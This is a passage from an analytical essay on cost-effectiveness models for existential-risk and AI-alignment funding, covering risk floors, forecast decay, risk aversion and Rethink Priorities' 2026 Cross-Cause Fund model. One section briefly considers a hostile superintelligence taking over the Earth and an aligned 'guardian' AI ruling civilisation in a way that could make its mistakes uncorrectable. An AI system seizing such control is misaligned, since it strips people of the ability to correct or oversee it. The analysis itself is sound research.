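In the time-of-perils scenarios, the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 a year and never goes lower. This floor largely determines how long a reduction in risk goes on counting. At that rate, humanity can expect about 10,000 more years, and its chance of surviving another million is about 10⁻⁴³. Setting the floor there in effect assumes that a technologically advanced civilisation cannot last, although the Earth may stay habitable for some 500 million years.

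Lowering the floor lengthens the future in proportion. In the one-century example, the gain is 200 years with a floor of 1 in 10,000, 2,000 years with 1 in 100,000 and 20,000 years with 1 in a million. Growth makes the floor matter more. The value of the safe future is roughly proportional to 1/floor without growth, (1/floor)² with linear growth and (1/floor)⁴ with cubic growth, so a floor ten times lower makes the cubic figure in the table about 10,000 times larger. Nobody has measured the floor, and an alignment researcher's results provide no evidence about it.

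The default has some merit, because a 99% chance of surviving each century does not seem pessimistic and the risk in later millennia could as easily rise as fall. But it is hard to believe that the rate never changes. On this assumption, a civilisation that had already lasted two million years would be no more likely to survive the next ten thousand years than one that had only just escaped the time of perils.

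One alternative is to treat the rate as unknown and lower the estimate as humanity survives. Suppose the risk per century is constant and equally likely to be any value from 0% to 100%. Then the chance of extinction is a half in the first century, a third in the second if humanity survives the first, and a quarter in the third if it survives the second. The chance of surviving n centuries is 1/(n + 1). This makes extinction in the present century far more likely than Ord estimates, yet it puts the chance of surviving a million years at about 1 in 10,000 instead of 10⁻⁴³.

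A small chance that the floor is much lower can therefore affect the expected gain more than the best guess does. A donor who gives a 90% chance to a floor of 1 in 10,000 a year and a 10% chance to one in a million should expect 109,000 years of safety, and the gain in the example rises from 200 years to about 2,200. Muñoz Morán proves that the value of the future stays finite in the scenarios considered if the risk settles at some level above zero. The proof fails if the risk falls to zero or if value grows exponentially without limit.

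### Events that erase the difference

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) examines the worry that the effects of present actions fade before they add up to much. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on the far future, which Tarsney takes to begin in a thousand years. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on dangerous pathogens would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in a thousand years.

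After that date, two kinds of event can cancel the benefit. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the research saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species could have evolved, so that the universe would eventually have had a civilisation anyway. Tarsney gives these events a constant yearly rate, which works like a discount rate on the future. He calls resistance to them "persistence". Muñoz Morán uses the same word for how long the research keeps lowering the risk, but Tarsney uses it for how long humanity's survival continues to make a difference, however briefly the research lowered the risk.

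According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, if humanity spreads through space and value grows with the cube of time, the research is better than the health programmes as long as the yearly rate is below 0.000135. Rethink Priorities' floor of 0.0001 is just under that threshold. Doubling the floor to 0.0002, which would also be reasonable, would reverse the ranking. Tarsney also models a future in which humanity stays on Earth and stops growing, and in that model survival adds much less to the value of the research.

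His conclusion is more favourable to longtermism than the objection he started from. He chose empirical assumptions that count against it, and once he allows for uncertainty about the rate and about which model is right, the research does well in expected value. But much of that value may come from very small probabilities of an enormous future. The washing-out objection therefore fails to move a risk-neutral donor, and leaves one who distrusts such bets with a reason to hesitate. (Rethink Priorities' 2026 model handles washing out with a factor of its own.)

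### Trusting distant forecasts less

Even if humanity survives for thousands of years, an estimate of what those years will be worth could be wrong. In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, David Bernard tried to measure how quickly such estimates become less reliable.

The data come from eight randomised trials of development programmes, including deworming in Kenya, cash grants in Uganda and psychotherapy in Pakistan, with follow-ups of 5 to 20 years. For each trial, Bernard used a statistical method to predict the later results from the early ones, then compared the predictions with what happened. After a correction for the method's slight underprediction of benefits, the average squared error grew by 0.0009 for each extra year of forecasting, in units based on the spread of outcomes among people who didn't receive the programme.

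A Bayesian combines a forecast with a prior, meaning what they believed before seeing it. Bernard sets the prior at zero, as if a programme picked at random were as likely to do harm as good, and gives the forecast a weight of

variance of the prior ÷ (variance of the prior + variance of the forecast error)

The prior's variance is 0.054, taken from the trials' real effects. The forecast gets half the weight at about 60 years, when its variance equals the prior's. Its weight falls to 10% after 561 years and to 1% after 6,168 years.

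This discount shrinks the value of later years whether or not the project is still lowering the risk, so it applies to the length of the future. If each year of survival is equally valuable before discounting, a thousand years count as about 177 and a million years as only about 600. In the example with one dangerous century, the discount reduces a gain of 200 years to about 6.

The weight on each year eventually falls in inverse proportion to time, so growth in the stakes can offset or exceed the decline. With linear growth, each distant year counts about as much as the one before, and with cubic growth it counts for more. *When Decay Meets Stakes*, an essay posted on effective altruism's main discussion forum, makes a similar point: longtermism can still hold when predictions become less reliable over time, if the stakes grow.

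The measured rate is also very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031 a year, so the trials are consistent with no loss of accuracy. Everything after year 20 is extrapolation, and when Bernard lets the error grow faster or slower than linearly, the time until a forecast keeps only a tenth of its weight ranges from 68 to 13,276 years.

A more basic doubt is whether extinction resembles a development programme. The effect of a cash grant can fade or spread in ways that are hard to foresee, whereas extinction is permanent. The remaining uncertainty is about how long the survivors would have lasted and how good their lives would have been. Bernard accepts that extinction projects usually aim to move the world into a safer state rather than produce a lasting stream of small benefits, but argues that the difference between a world with the project and a world without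 it can still be treated as a stream of value. That seems fair, but the discount comes from assuming that the prior is equally spread out for every future year. If the range of plausible effects widens with time as fast as the forecast error does, the weight never falls. A widening range may be the better assumption for extinction, because the possible stakes grow as the future lengthens.

### Could aligned AI end the danger?

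The gain is large only if the risk later falls. Thorstad points out that the power of new technology, the usual reason for thinking the present is dangerous, is also a reason to expect more danger later. He considers three arguments that the risk will drop anyway.

Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would grow wiser. Thorstad questions whether that would reduce the risk enough. For example, if a country with 5% of the world's population began to care about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as many people to protect. He thinks the hypothesis needs a change orders of magnitude larger.

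Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety, since they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but objects that risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas AI and engineered pandemics become more dangerous as technology advances. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country would rather let others pay for it.

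Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total existential risk from natural causes at 1 in 10,000 over the next century. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would be unlikely to spare a colony on Mars.

Thorstad sets aside a fourth argument in a footnote as too difficult for one paper, but it is the most important one for alignment work. A superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, could end the dangerous period if it were aligned. It might detect a pathogen before it spread, stop anyone building a misaligned rival system, or put civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other threat. Alignment research might therefore help create a safer time, whereas pandemic research can only help humanity reach one.

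One answer is that surviving AI doesn't guarantee an AI that protects humanity from other dangers. Governments might halt development, or rival states might each control an aligned system and use it against the others. The other dangers would then remain. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* observes that alignment is worth much less if a nuclear war is coming soon, and much more if it makes such a war less likely. A superintelligence would also speed up the invention of both new weapons and defences against them.

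The protection would also have to last. A guardian that failed after a thousand years would leave humanity with a future of roughly a thousand years. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today will have descendants millions of years from now. Supporters can reply that software can copy itself and check the copies for errors, which no human institution has managed. But a system secure enough to rule out every threat for a million years might also make its own mistakes impossible to correct. Keeping humanity alive while destroying most of its potential would be an existential catastrophe on the usual definition, but it would count as a success in the models above.

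If surviving AI automatically brings the drop in risk, the drop lengthens the future, and the 200-year example already includes it. But a project might also make a guardian more likely in worlds where humanity would have survived the century anyway. The example leaves out this very long-lasting effect. Survivors have about 10,000 years ahead of them with a guardian, and about 400 without one if the risk stays at 20% a century. Since the chance of surviving this century is 80%, each percentage-point increase in the chance of a guardian adds about 77 years to humanity's expected future.

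None of the answers shows that a lasting period of low risk is impossible, and even a small chance of one can matter a great deal to a risk-neutral donor. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% a century forever, and a 1% chance that it falls after this century to one in a million a year. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then adds about 210 expected years, slightly more than if the donor were certain that the risk would fall to 1 in 10,000 a year. About 95% of that gain comes from the 1% chance that the risk falls.

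## Counting only the next few generations, and disliking long odds

A donor who distrusts forecasts about the distant future can count only the next few generations. Preventing extinction would still save everyone alive today, along with their children and grandchildren, and many supporters of existential risk work think that is reason enough to fund it. In 2023 Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities tested this "common-sense case" by comparing risk reduction with health and animal charities, counting only effects within the next 120 to 180 years. She based that range on when her own grandchildren and great-great-grandchildren might die. She also assumed that population and quality of life would stay at or slightly above today's levels.

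### Twelve invented projects

Duffy modeled twelve hypothetical $100 million projects that could target misalignment or any other existential risk. She measured the risk that a successful project removes in absolute basis points per $1 billion. A backfire does 10% to 60% as much harm as a success does good, or 10% to 100% in the four projects least likely to have any effect.

| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance the effect is good | Basis points removed per $1 billion, if it helps | Expected basis points per $1 billion | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
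|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.2 | 13 |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 1–10 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 1–10 | 1.5 | 200 |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 1–10 | 3.2 | 374 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5–15 | 7.2 | 844 |
| 8 | 90% | 55% | 5–15 | 3.5 | 422 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50–150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50–150 | 72 | 8,525 |
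| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500–1,000 | 567 | 67,125 |
| 12 | 20% | 55% | 500–1,000 | 55 | 6,320 |

In most rows, each expected basis point per $1 billion is worth about 118 DALYs per $1,000. That roughly matches 150 years of life for each of 8 billion people, so the model seems to credit each life saved with the full 150 years, as if the catastrophe were about to happen. If it were equally likely in every year of that period, each life saved would gain about half as many years on average, and the scores would roughly halve.

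The comparison is with bed nets from the Against Malaria Foundation, cage-free campaigns and two projects for farmed shrimp. One shrimp project stuns them before slaughter, and the other, which is hypothetical, reduces harmful ammonia in their water. Duffy did not know what the ammonia project would cost or whether it would work, and used the stunning project's figures for both.

The table gives the expected risk reduction a project would need to match each comparator or beat it tenfold, assuming 118 DALYs per basis point.

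| Comparator | DALYs per $1,000 | Basis points per $1 billion to match it | To beat it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp ammonia, higher moral weights | 1,471 | 12.5 | 125 |
| Cage-free campaigns, higher moral weights | 1,132 | 9.6 | 96 |
| Cage-free campaigns, lower moral weights | 73 | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| Shrimp stunning, higher moral weights | 38 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Bed nets | 19.1 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| Shrimp ammonia, lower moral weights | 18.5 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
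| Shrimp stunning, lower moral weights | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

### What it takes to win by a factor of ten

Duffy treats two options as competitive unless one is at least ten times as good as the other, because the inputs are rough. With moral weights close to Rethink Priorities' own, only Scenario 11, the least plausible of the twelve, beats cage-free campaigns and the ammonia project by that margin. In that scenario, a $100 million project would have an 81% chance of reducing the risk, and on average it would lower the risk by more than half a percentage point.

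The finding depends partly on how she spaced the scenarios. The tenfold threshold for hens is about 96 basis points per $1 billion, and the scenarios jump from 72 to 567. Her plausibility rating also adds more penalty points the more risk a project removes, so the project with the largest effect was always likely to be rated the least plausible.

According to Clatterbuck, existential risk researchers typically estimate in surveys that an effective project reduces existential risk by 0.1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion. The low end scores about 12, slightly worse than bed nets, and the high end scores about 1,180, about as good as cage-free campaigns. A project would have to be about ten times as effective as the top of that range to score ten times as high as the campaigns.

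Lower moral weights change this a good deal. The higher weights give a hen an average welfare range of 0.29 if it is sentient, meaning the gap between its best and worst experiences is 29% as wide as a human's. The lower weights put it between 0.01 and 0.04. With these lower weights, cage-free campaigns score 73, and Scenarios 7 and 9 to 12 all score at least ten times as high. Scenarios 1 to 6 and 8 still don't reach that threshold, although most score higher than the campaigns. The ammonia project's score falls much further, from 1,471 to about that of bed nets, because the lower weights for shrimp are only 0.001 to 0.01.

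Even the higher weights depend on a few optimistic values. The distribution for hens runs from 0.02 to 1 and the one for shrimp from 0.01 to 2, and both have a median of about 0.14. Their long upper tails raise the averages to 0.29 for hens and 0.44 for shrimp. Using the median for hens would halve the campaigns' score. A risk-neutral donor should use the average, but is then relying on unlikely high values for animals, much as they do for extinction risk.

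Existential risk work needs to reduce risk by only about 1.6 basis points per $1 billion to be ten times as cost-effective as bed nets. Scenarios 4 and 5 are almost exactly at that threshold, and all the later ones exceed it. If the surveyed researchers are roughly right about effect sizes, a donor who gives animals no weight can therefore prefer existential risk work without caring about anybody born after 2200.

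### Are the risk reductions realistic?

An earlier estimate, *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, counts only people already alive and reaches a much less favourable result. It assumes a 1% risk of extinction this century, and that spending $1 billion a year for the whole century would reduce this to 0.99%. That is 0.01 basis points per $1 billion, about a twentieth of the reduction in Duffy's weakest scenario. The resulting cost per year of life saved is between $1,500 and $26,000, with an average of $9,200, whereas bed nets cost about $52 per DALY on Duffy's figures.

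Her scenarios also make generous assumptions about the odds that a risk-reduction project has an effect. Even the most conservative scenario gives a $100 million project a 20% chance, whereas the AI megaproject in the 2023 tool had a 2.7% chance and cost well over a hundred times as much. With a 5% baseline risk, the megaproject removes about 0.17 basis points of risk per $1 billion, which makes it about as cost-effective as bed nets if only the next 150 years count.

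Neither estimate allows for diminishing returns. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* says funders will probably spend tens of billions of dollars on existential risk over the next few decades, and guesses that additional donations will achieve 10 to 100 times less per dollar than the first billion. A tenfold reduction would lower Scenario 6 from 374 to 37, and a hundredfold reduction would lower it to about 4, well below bed nets. Returns to health spending also diminish, but a tenfold drop would be surprising. Duffy had already assumed that cage-free campaigns are 20% to 60% less cost-effective than they were in 2019.

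### Disliking the chance of achieving nothing

Scenarios 7 and 9 score almost the same, but Scenario 7 has an 81% chance of reducing the risk and Scenario 9 only 11%. A risk-neutral donor has little reason to care about that difference. Many people would care, and Duffy examined their reasons in a companion report for Rethink Priorities, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* The report starts with a choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The second option has the higher expected value (12 lives against 9.9), but a 99% chance of saving nobody.

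A donor who prefers the first option on those grounds is averse to making no difference. To model this, Duffy and Clatterbuck adapted a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and gives the worst ones extra weight. When a commenter asked how she had set the "moderate" level of extra weight and whether surveys might help, Duffy replied that she had used her intuition and a Twitter poll. Respondents chose between saving 10 lives for certain and saving 1,000 with some probability. A risk-neutral person takes the gamble whenever the chance is above 1%. About a third of the risk-averse respondents would take it only if the chance was above 5%, and she judged that a reasonable level for "moderate".

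In a simple version of the theory, the donor takes the probability of doing at least a certain amount of good and raises it to a fixed power. A power of 1.54 makes a 5% chance count as 1%, which matches the poll answer. The 1% chance of saving 1,200 people then counts as 0.084% and scores 1 life instead of 12, while the safer option's score hardly changes.

The penalty grows as the odds get longer. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people is worth 8,000 lives to a risk-neutral donor. The rule divides that by about 1,700, leaving 4.8 lives, so a donor who follows it would rather save five people for certain.

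Now suppose the project also has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing extinction, a tenth of its chance of success. Its risk-neutral value is still 7,200 lives. Under the rule, the donor gives extra weight to the worst outcome, so the harm counts for about 1.54 times its expected size, or 1,230 lives. The project's score is therefore about −1,200, which is much worse than doing nothing.

The report's results follow this pattern. It models a "risky" existential risk project, with a large effect but a low chance of success, and a "conservative" one, with a smaller effect but a higher chance. The benefit lasts 100 to 1,000 years in the near-term versions and 10,000 to 100,000 years in the long-term versions. The scores are exponents of ten, with a minus sign marking harm, so 3 means 1,000 units of good per $1,000 and −3 means 1,000 units of harm. The units can differ between columns, so only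 comparisons within a column are reliable.

| Project | Risk-neutral | Averse to making no difference (moderate) | Averse to unclear probabilities (lower) | Averse to unclear probabilities (higher) | Averse to the worst outcomes (moderate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term risky | 5.0 | −5.3 | 3.7 | −5.1 | 4.3 |
| Long-term conservative | 4.6 | −3.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Near-term risky | 3.2 | −3.3 | 1.7 | −3.1 | 2.3 |
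| Near-term conservative | 2.8 | −1.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Shrimp ammonia | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Bed nets | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

At the moderate level of aversion, all four risk projects are worse than doing nothing. A longer future doesn't change this, because it raises the stakes of a backfire as well as of a success. In the near-generations study, even a slight aversion of this kind turns every scenario with a 45% chance of backfire negative, including Scenario 9. Scenario 7 stays positive under small to moderate aversion.

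The same attitude changes rankings within a cause. Rethink Priorities also modelled a campaign for road safety laws that has about a 24% chance of succeeding and almost the same expected value as bed nets. Low to moderate aversion cuts its score by at least half. (The simple rule above gives 54%.)

### What the poll can support

"Moderate" may be a misleading name for the 5% threshold. If only a third of the risk-averse respondents demanded that much, the typical respondent was less averse, and some were presumably not averse at all. But even at a 3% threshold, the model advises against all of the existential risk projects in the report. A donor's view of these projects therefore depends on whether they would give up saving 10 lives for certain to take a 1% chance of saving 1,000, or would insist on a 3% chance, and few people could say with confidence which they would do.

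The poll also covered only chances of a few per cent, while an alignment project may have a chance of a few in a million. With the simple rule, a 3% threshold divides the value of a one-in-a-million chance by about 76, while a 5% threshold divides it by about 1,700. A different rule could fit the respondents' answers equally well and give a very different penalty. The answers also don't show how respondents would treat a project that might backfire, since the worst outcome in the poll was saving nobody.

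### Disliking unclear probabilities

Some donors would accept long odds if they trusted the numbers. Rethink Priorities gives the example of an option with an estimated 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and a 1% chance of killing 1,800. Its expected value is 18 lives saved. Suppose the true chances could equally well be 4% and 0%, which would make it worth 48 lives, or 2% and 2%, which would make it worth −12. The average is still 18. A donor who dislikes ambiguity gives the worse estimate more than half the weight. If that estimate gets 70%, the option is worth 6 lives, and if it gets more than 80%, the option's expected value is negative.

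This donor counts any reduction in the probability of catastrophe as a benefit, whether or not the catastrophe would have happened. That removes much of the penalty on long odds, so a project's value depends on whether the plausible estimates agree that it helps. In the table, the long-term conservative project keeps nearly all its value and beats every other project even at the higher level of aversion, while both risky projects count as harmful. The ammonia project loses value because shrimp may not be sentient. Aversion to ambiguity can therefore lead a donor to prefer a reliable way of reducing risk to a speculative way of helping animals.

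It seems more sensible to credit a project for lowering the probability of extinction than to credit it only if it prevents an extinction that would otherwise have occurred, since nobody will ever learn which projects did that. Duffy suggests the truth may lie in between, because a grant can contribute to a series of projects that together prevent a catastrophe when none could do so alone.

### Fearing the worst outcomes

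Buchak's original theory applies to how the whole world turns out, regardless of who caused it. Applied that way, the extra weight on bad outcomes can favour reducing risk. For example, a town of 1,000 people might face a 10% chance of a flood that would kill everyone. One project cuts that chance to 9%, saving about 10 expected lives. Another cures ten residents of a fatal disease, which saves 9 expected lives because the flood might kill them anyway. With the same power of 1.54, the flood project is worth more than 14 lives and the cure 8.5.

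Under this rule, the boost multiplies the value of preventing the worst outcome by at most 1.54, whereas an aversion to making no difference can divide a project's value by thousands.

Aversion to bad outcomes may also help other causes more. Duffy's list of such outcomes includes worlds in which hens or shrimp are sentient and suffering immensely. Hens probably already suffer so much that this aversion adds value to cage-free campaigns, and in the table the near-term risky project drops from slightly ahead of them to well behind. In the near-generations study, risk reduction gains on the other causes, but the main comparisons stay the same.

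### The case for staying risk-neutral

*On expected utility, part 2*, an essay defending expected utility theory, argues that a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives is better than saving one life for certain, even though a donor who takes the gamble will almost certainly save nobody. If the one certain survivor is picked at random from the same 1,000 people, each of them has a 0.1% chance of being saved. The gamble gives each of them a 1% chance, so all of them should want the donor to take it.

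Repeated choices also favour risk neutrality. If donors chose 10,000 separate times between a 99% chance of saving 10 lives and a 1% chance of saving 1,200, always gambling would save about 120,000 people on average, against 99,000 for always playing safe, and it would save more people about 96% of the time. This argument is weaker for extinction because the bets aren't independent. If alignment can't be solved in time, thousands of alignment grants will fail together.

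The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *On the desire to make a difference*, considers people who accept that existential risk work has the higher expected value but still prefer to relieve poverty. She argues that a common way of justifying this preference is perhaps morally suspect, because it departs from pure benevolence. In an invented case that shows how, a coin toss will decide whether ten people die (heads) or nobody does (tails). A donor can pull a lever so that nobody dies on heads and nine people die on tails. Pulling it improves the prospects, since a 50% chance of nine deaths is better than a 50% chance of ten. But the donor's contribution would be either ten lives saved or nine people killed, which scores about −2.5 at the moderate level of aversion. The donor therefore refuses, leaving the world worse in expectation to avoid being the cause of harm.

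*Better difference-making views* extends the worry to nearly every action. Any intervention might set off a distant chain of events that ends in a tornado, and so might doing nothing. The two chances may be equal, but the donor counts only the tornado that their action caused. Taken seriously, this attitude could favour doing nothing over donating to almost any charity, including those that distribute bed nets.

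These objections apply to aversion to making no difference, but largely not to the other two kinds of aversion. Buchak argues in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?* that risk and ambiguity can each give a donor good reason to divide money among several charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one. For alignment work, that could mean a smaller share of the budget rather than none.

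Rethink Priorities found no decisive argument for any one of these theories. It planned to keep calculating expected value, add risk-averse theories, and look for options that do well under all of them. Cage-free campaigns pass that test easily, but a project with a tiny chance of preventing extinction will almost always fail it, however large the benefit, because at least one of the theories penalises long odds heavily. Rethink Priorities' 2026 fund still lists risk attitudes among the key uncertainties.

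## Rethink Priorities' 2026 model and the Cross-Cause Fund

On 20 May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among eight other funds in proportions calculated with a new cost-effectiveness model. Users of the 2023 tool had to decide for themselves what to do with its scores. Donors can also run the new model on their own assumptions through Donor Compass, a free online quiz with an advanced mode.

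Two of the eight funds, GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund, work on global health. Three work on animal welfare. The other three try to prevent global catastrophes. Sentinel Bio supports work against pandemics. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, runs one fund for nuclear weapons policy and another called the Frontier AI Fund. The model includes alignment work only as part of what the Frontier AI Fund supports.

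### From simulations to a budget

Rethink Priorities first simulates what extra money achieves in each fund, running each simulation thousands to millions of times. This produces a range of possible results for each fund that doesn't depend on what a donor values.

The model represents values as worldviews. Each worldview is a set of answers to questions such as how much a chicken's suffering matters, how much the distant future counts and how to treat unlikely outcomes. Rethink Priorities gives each worldview a credence, which is how likely it thinks the worldview is to be right. The launch version had 14 worldviews.

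Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* goes through the calculation with data from 31 March 2026. Its first worldview is risk-neutral and cares only about humans. It counts effects in full for the first five years and then less and less: 95% up to year 10, 85% up to year 20, 70% up to year 100, 50% up to year 500 and 10% after that. For each kind of effect,

score = moral weight × sum over all periods of (effect in the period × weight on the period)

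For GiveWell's fund, $1 million saves 11,706 years of human life in the first period, 910 in the second, 325 in the third, 65 in the fourth and none later. Each year of life has a moral weight of 1, so these add up to about 13,000. Reduced disability and higher incomes bring the total to 20,024.

Each fund also has a returns curve, a multiplier that starts at 1 and falls as the fund receives more money. At 0.5, another dollar buys half as much as the first. The model allocates an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million. After each step, it recalculates what each fund would achieve with more money.

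The best fund differs between worldviews, so the model has to combine them. One method divides the budget in proportion to the credence in each worldview and allocates each share by that worldview's scores. Another, maximising expected choiceworthiness, averages each fund's scores across the worldviews and gives the money to the fund with the highest average. Nash bargaining treats the worldviews as parties to a negotiation and looks for a split from which all of them gain.

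The choice of method can matter more than the credences. In one example, a donor with $10 million gives 20% credence to the risk-neutral worldview and 80% to one skeptical of optimistic estimates. The first method allocates $8 million to GiveWell and $2 million to Sentinel Bio. The second allocates everything to Sentinel Bio, because even a fifth of its risk-neutral score exceeds any score GiveWell could get. Rethink Priorities assigns a credence to each method and averages the recommended splits, weighted by those credences.

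Rethink Priorities has revised the model since the launch. The table shows the main differences between the May version and the current methodology.

| | At launch | Current methodology |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of combining worldviews | Nine | Six |
| Weight on later effects | One discount for each period | A wash-out factor and a cluelessness factor for each period |
| AI's effect on other work | One discount on all non-AI funds | A multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 |
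| Extreme estimates and attitudes to risk | One combined risk profile | A sceptical profile and a separate risk profile |
| Years of human life | One category | Separate weights for years saved and years lived by people born later |

The wash-out factor allows for effects that fade and for a future smaller than the one assumed. The cluelessness factor allows for the possibility that a guess about whether distant effects are good or bad is arbitrary. The launch version didn't distinguish between the worldviews of people who distrust long-range forecasts and people who don't care about those not yet born, which Laura Duffy, who worked on the model, named as a weakness in May.

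### Third place, even for a risk-neutral donor

The walkthrough scores the human-focused funds as follows. The second column uses the same moral weights and time weights but gives less weight to the most optimistic results.

| Fund | Risk-neutral | Upside-sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's Frontier AI Fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
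| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

Under the risk-neutral worldview, the AI fund scores far higher than GiveWell but receives nothing, because the biosecurity fund, Sentinel Bio, scores ten times higher than the AI fund. A budget of $10 million goes entirely to Sentinel Bio. With $100 million, returns diminish enough that Sentinel Bio receives $60 million and the nuclear fund receives $40 million. The AI fund would receive money only after the other two had lost about nine-tenths of their effectiveness. It receives nothing in any of the walkthrough's seven example allocations, which include donors who care about animals and donors who mix several worldviews.

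If the AI fund's good and bad effects grew in proportion, its assumed tractability would have to rise about tenfold for it to lead.

Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says AI doesn't receive the whole budget because many AI projects are speculative, people need help today, and even slight risk aversion favours spreading the money. These are reasons to fund malaria nets as well as AI, but they don't explain why the risk-neutral donor, who has a strong concern for future people, chooses biosecurity and nuclear policy over AI with the March data.

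### Distrusting the best outcomes

The upside-sceptical profile ranks a fund's simulated results from worst to best. Everything up to the 97.5th percentile counts in full. Above that, the weight on a result at percentile p is

weight = e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (p − 97.5))

The weight falls to 1% at the 99th percentile and to zero from the 99.9th. The model then divides by the average weight, 0.978. Rethink Priorities prefers a gradual fade to a sharp cutoff, which would count one result in full and ignore another that was barely better.

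An invented example shows how this can make a good project score as harmful. In 1,000 runs, a project saves 1,000 lives in 20 of them, causes 1,000 deaths in 10 and does nothing in the other 970. On average, it saves a net 10 lives per run. All 20 successes lie above the 98th percentile, so after weighting they together count as 0.7 of a success. The 10 failures count in full, and the score drops from 10 to about −9.5.

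Now suppose the project has an effect ten times as often, but each effect is a tenth as large. It saves 100 lives in each of 200 runs and causes 100 deaths in each of 100 runs. The average is still 10 lives saved per run, but most of the successes now lie below the 97.5th percentile, and the sceptical score is about 8.

A risk-neutral donor has no reason to prefer either version of the project, but under the upside-sceptical profile one appears to help and the other to harm. The 2023 megaproject had only a 1.9% chance of lowering the risk, so it would also score below zero if every success were equally valuable.

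The score also depends on the exact threshold. If the rule simply ignored the top 1% of results, 10 successes in the first example would remain to cancel out the 10 failures, and the score would be about zero. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the threshold is a judgement call and that a different one would have changed the results.

Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* justifies the profile as protection against estimates inflated by speculative best cases. This concern is sensible, since a modeller who hopes a project will work may give it too long an upper tail. But the profile still gives full weight to simulations in which an AI project causes extinction and wipes out an enormous future, which are just as speculative. If the same fade also applied to the worst results, the project in the first example would score about 0.7, much lower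 than 10 but still positive. The profile therefore corrects for exaggerated claims but also makes harms count for more relative to benefits.

### Almost as much harm as good

According to the walkthrough, the catastrophe funds' scores turn negative because the model treats the most likely outcome as slightly harmful. That explanation doesn't fit the AI fund, whose sceptical score is negative and about 25 times the size of its positive risk-neutral score.

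Comparing the two scores shows how much of each fund's value comes from results that the sceptical profile discounts. Multiplying the sceptical score by the average weight of 0.978 gives the contribution of the results the profile keeps, and subtracting that from the risk-neutral score gives the contribution of the results it removes. The table uses units of 10³⁰.

| Fund | Results the profile removes | Everything else | Risk-neutral total |
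|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Fund | 27.6 | −26.5 | 1.1 |
| Sentinel Bio | 11.7 | −0.5 | 11.2 |
| Nuclear fund | 11.6 | −0.5 | 11.1 |

The AI fund's best outcomes are worth more than twice as much as Sentinel Bio's, but it ranks lower because its other outcomes do about 50 times as much harm. In the model, the AI fund has at least 0.96 units of expected harm for each unit of expected good. The 2023 megaproject had about 0.13.

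Much smaller changes in the AI fund's expected harm or benefit would therefore close the tenfold gap in tractability. The fund would draw level with Sentinel Bio if its expected harm fell by about 38% or its expected benefit rose by about 37%. If the expected harm rose by just over 4%, the fund's score would drop below zero, and a risk-neutral donor would pay to stop its work. No evidence about AI grants is nearly precise enough to distinguish these cases.

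The near-balance may reflect a considered view that AI work often backfires, for instance by speeding up the technology. It may also be partly due to chance. When simulated futures differ enormously in size, a few runs can dominate the average, as they did in the 2023 tool once it allowed a long future. If that happened here, rerunning the simulations could greatly raise or lower the AI fund's score.

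The balance of good and harm also determines how the AI fund scores when a donor is unsure which worldview is right. If the donor averages the risk-neutral and upside-sceptical scores, weighted by credence, Sentinel Bio's average is positive when the risk-neutral view gets more than about 4% credence. The AI fund's average is positive only when that view gets more than 96%.

Other profiles in the user guide penalise harm directly. One multiplies every harmful result by five, which would give the AI fund a score of about −10³² or lower. Some donors give extra weight to avoiding harm, but on these figures, even one who weighted harms only 5% more than benefits would reject the AI fund. Many people would regard such a donor as barely risk-averse.

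### What lies behind the AI estimate

According to the current methodology, the model's least certain inputs include AI's share of total extinction risk and the amount of risk that particular projects can remove. The methodology gives no figure for either, or for the probability that AI work has no effect or backfires. It also gives no returns curve for the AI fund. Rethink Priorities keeps its fund-by-fund inputs in a separate document and charts the results in an online data viewer.

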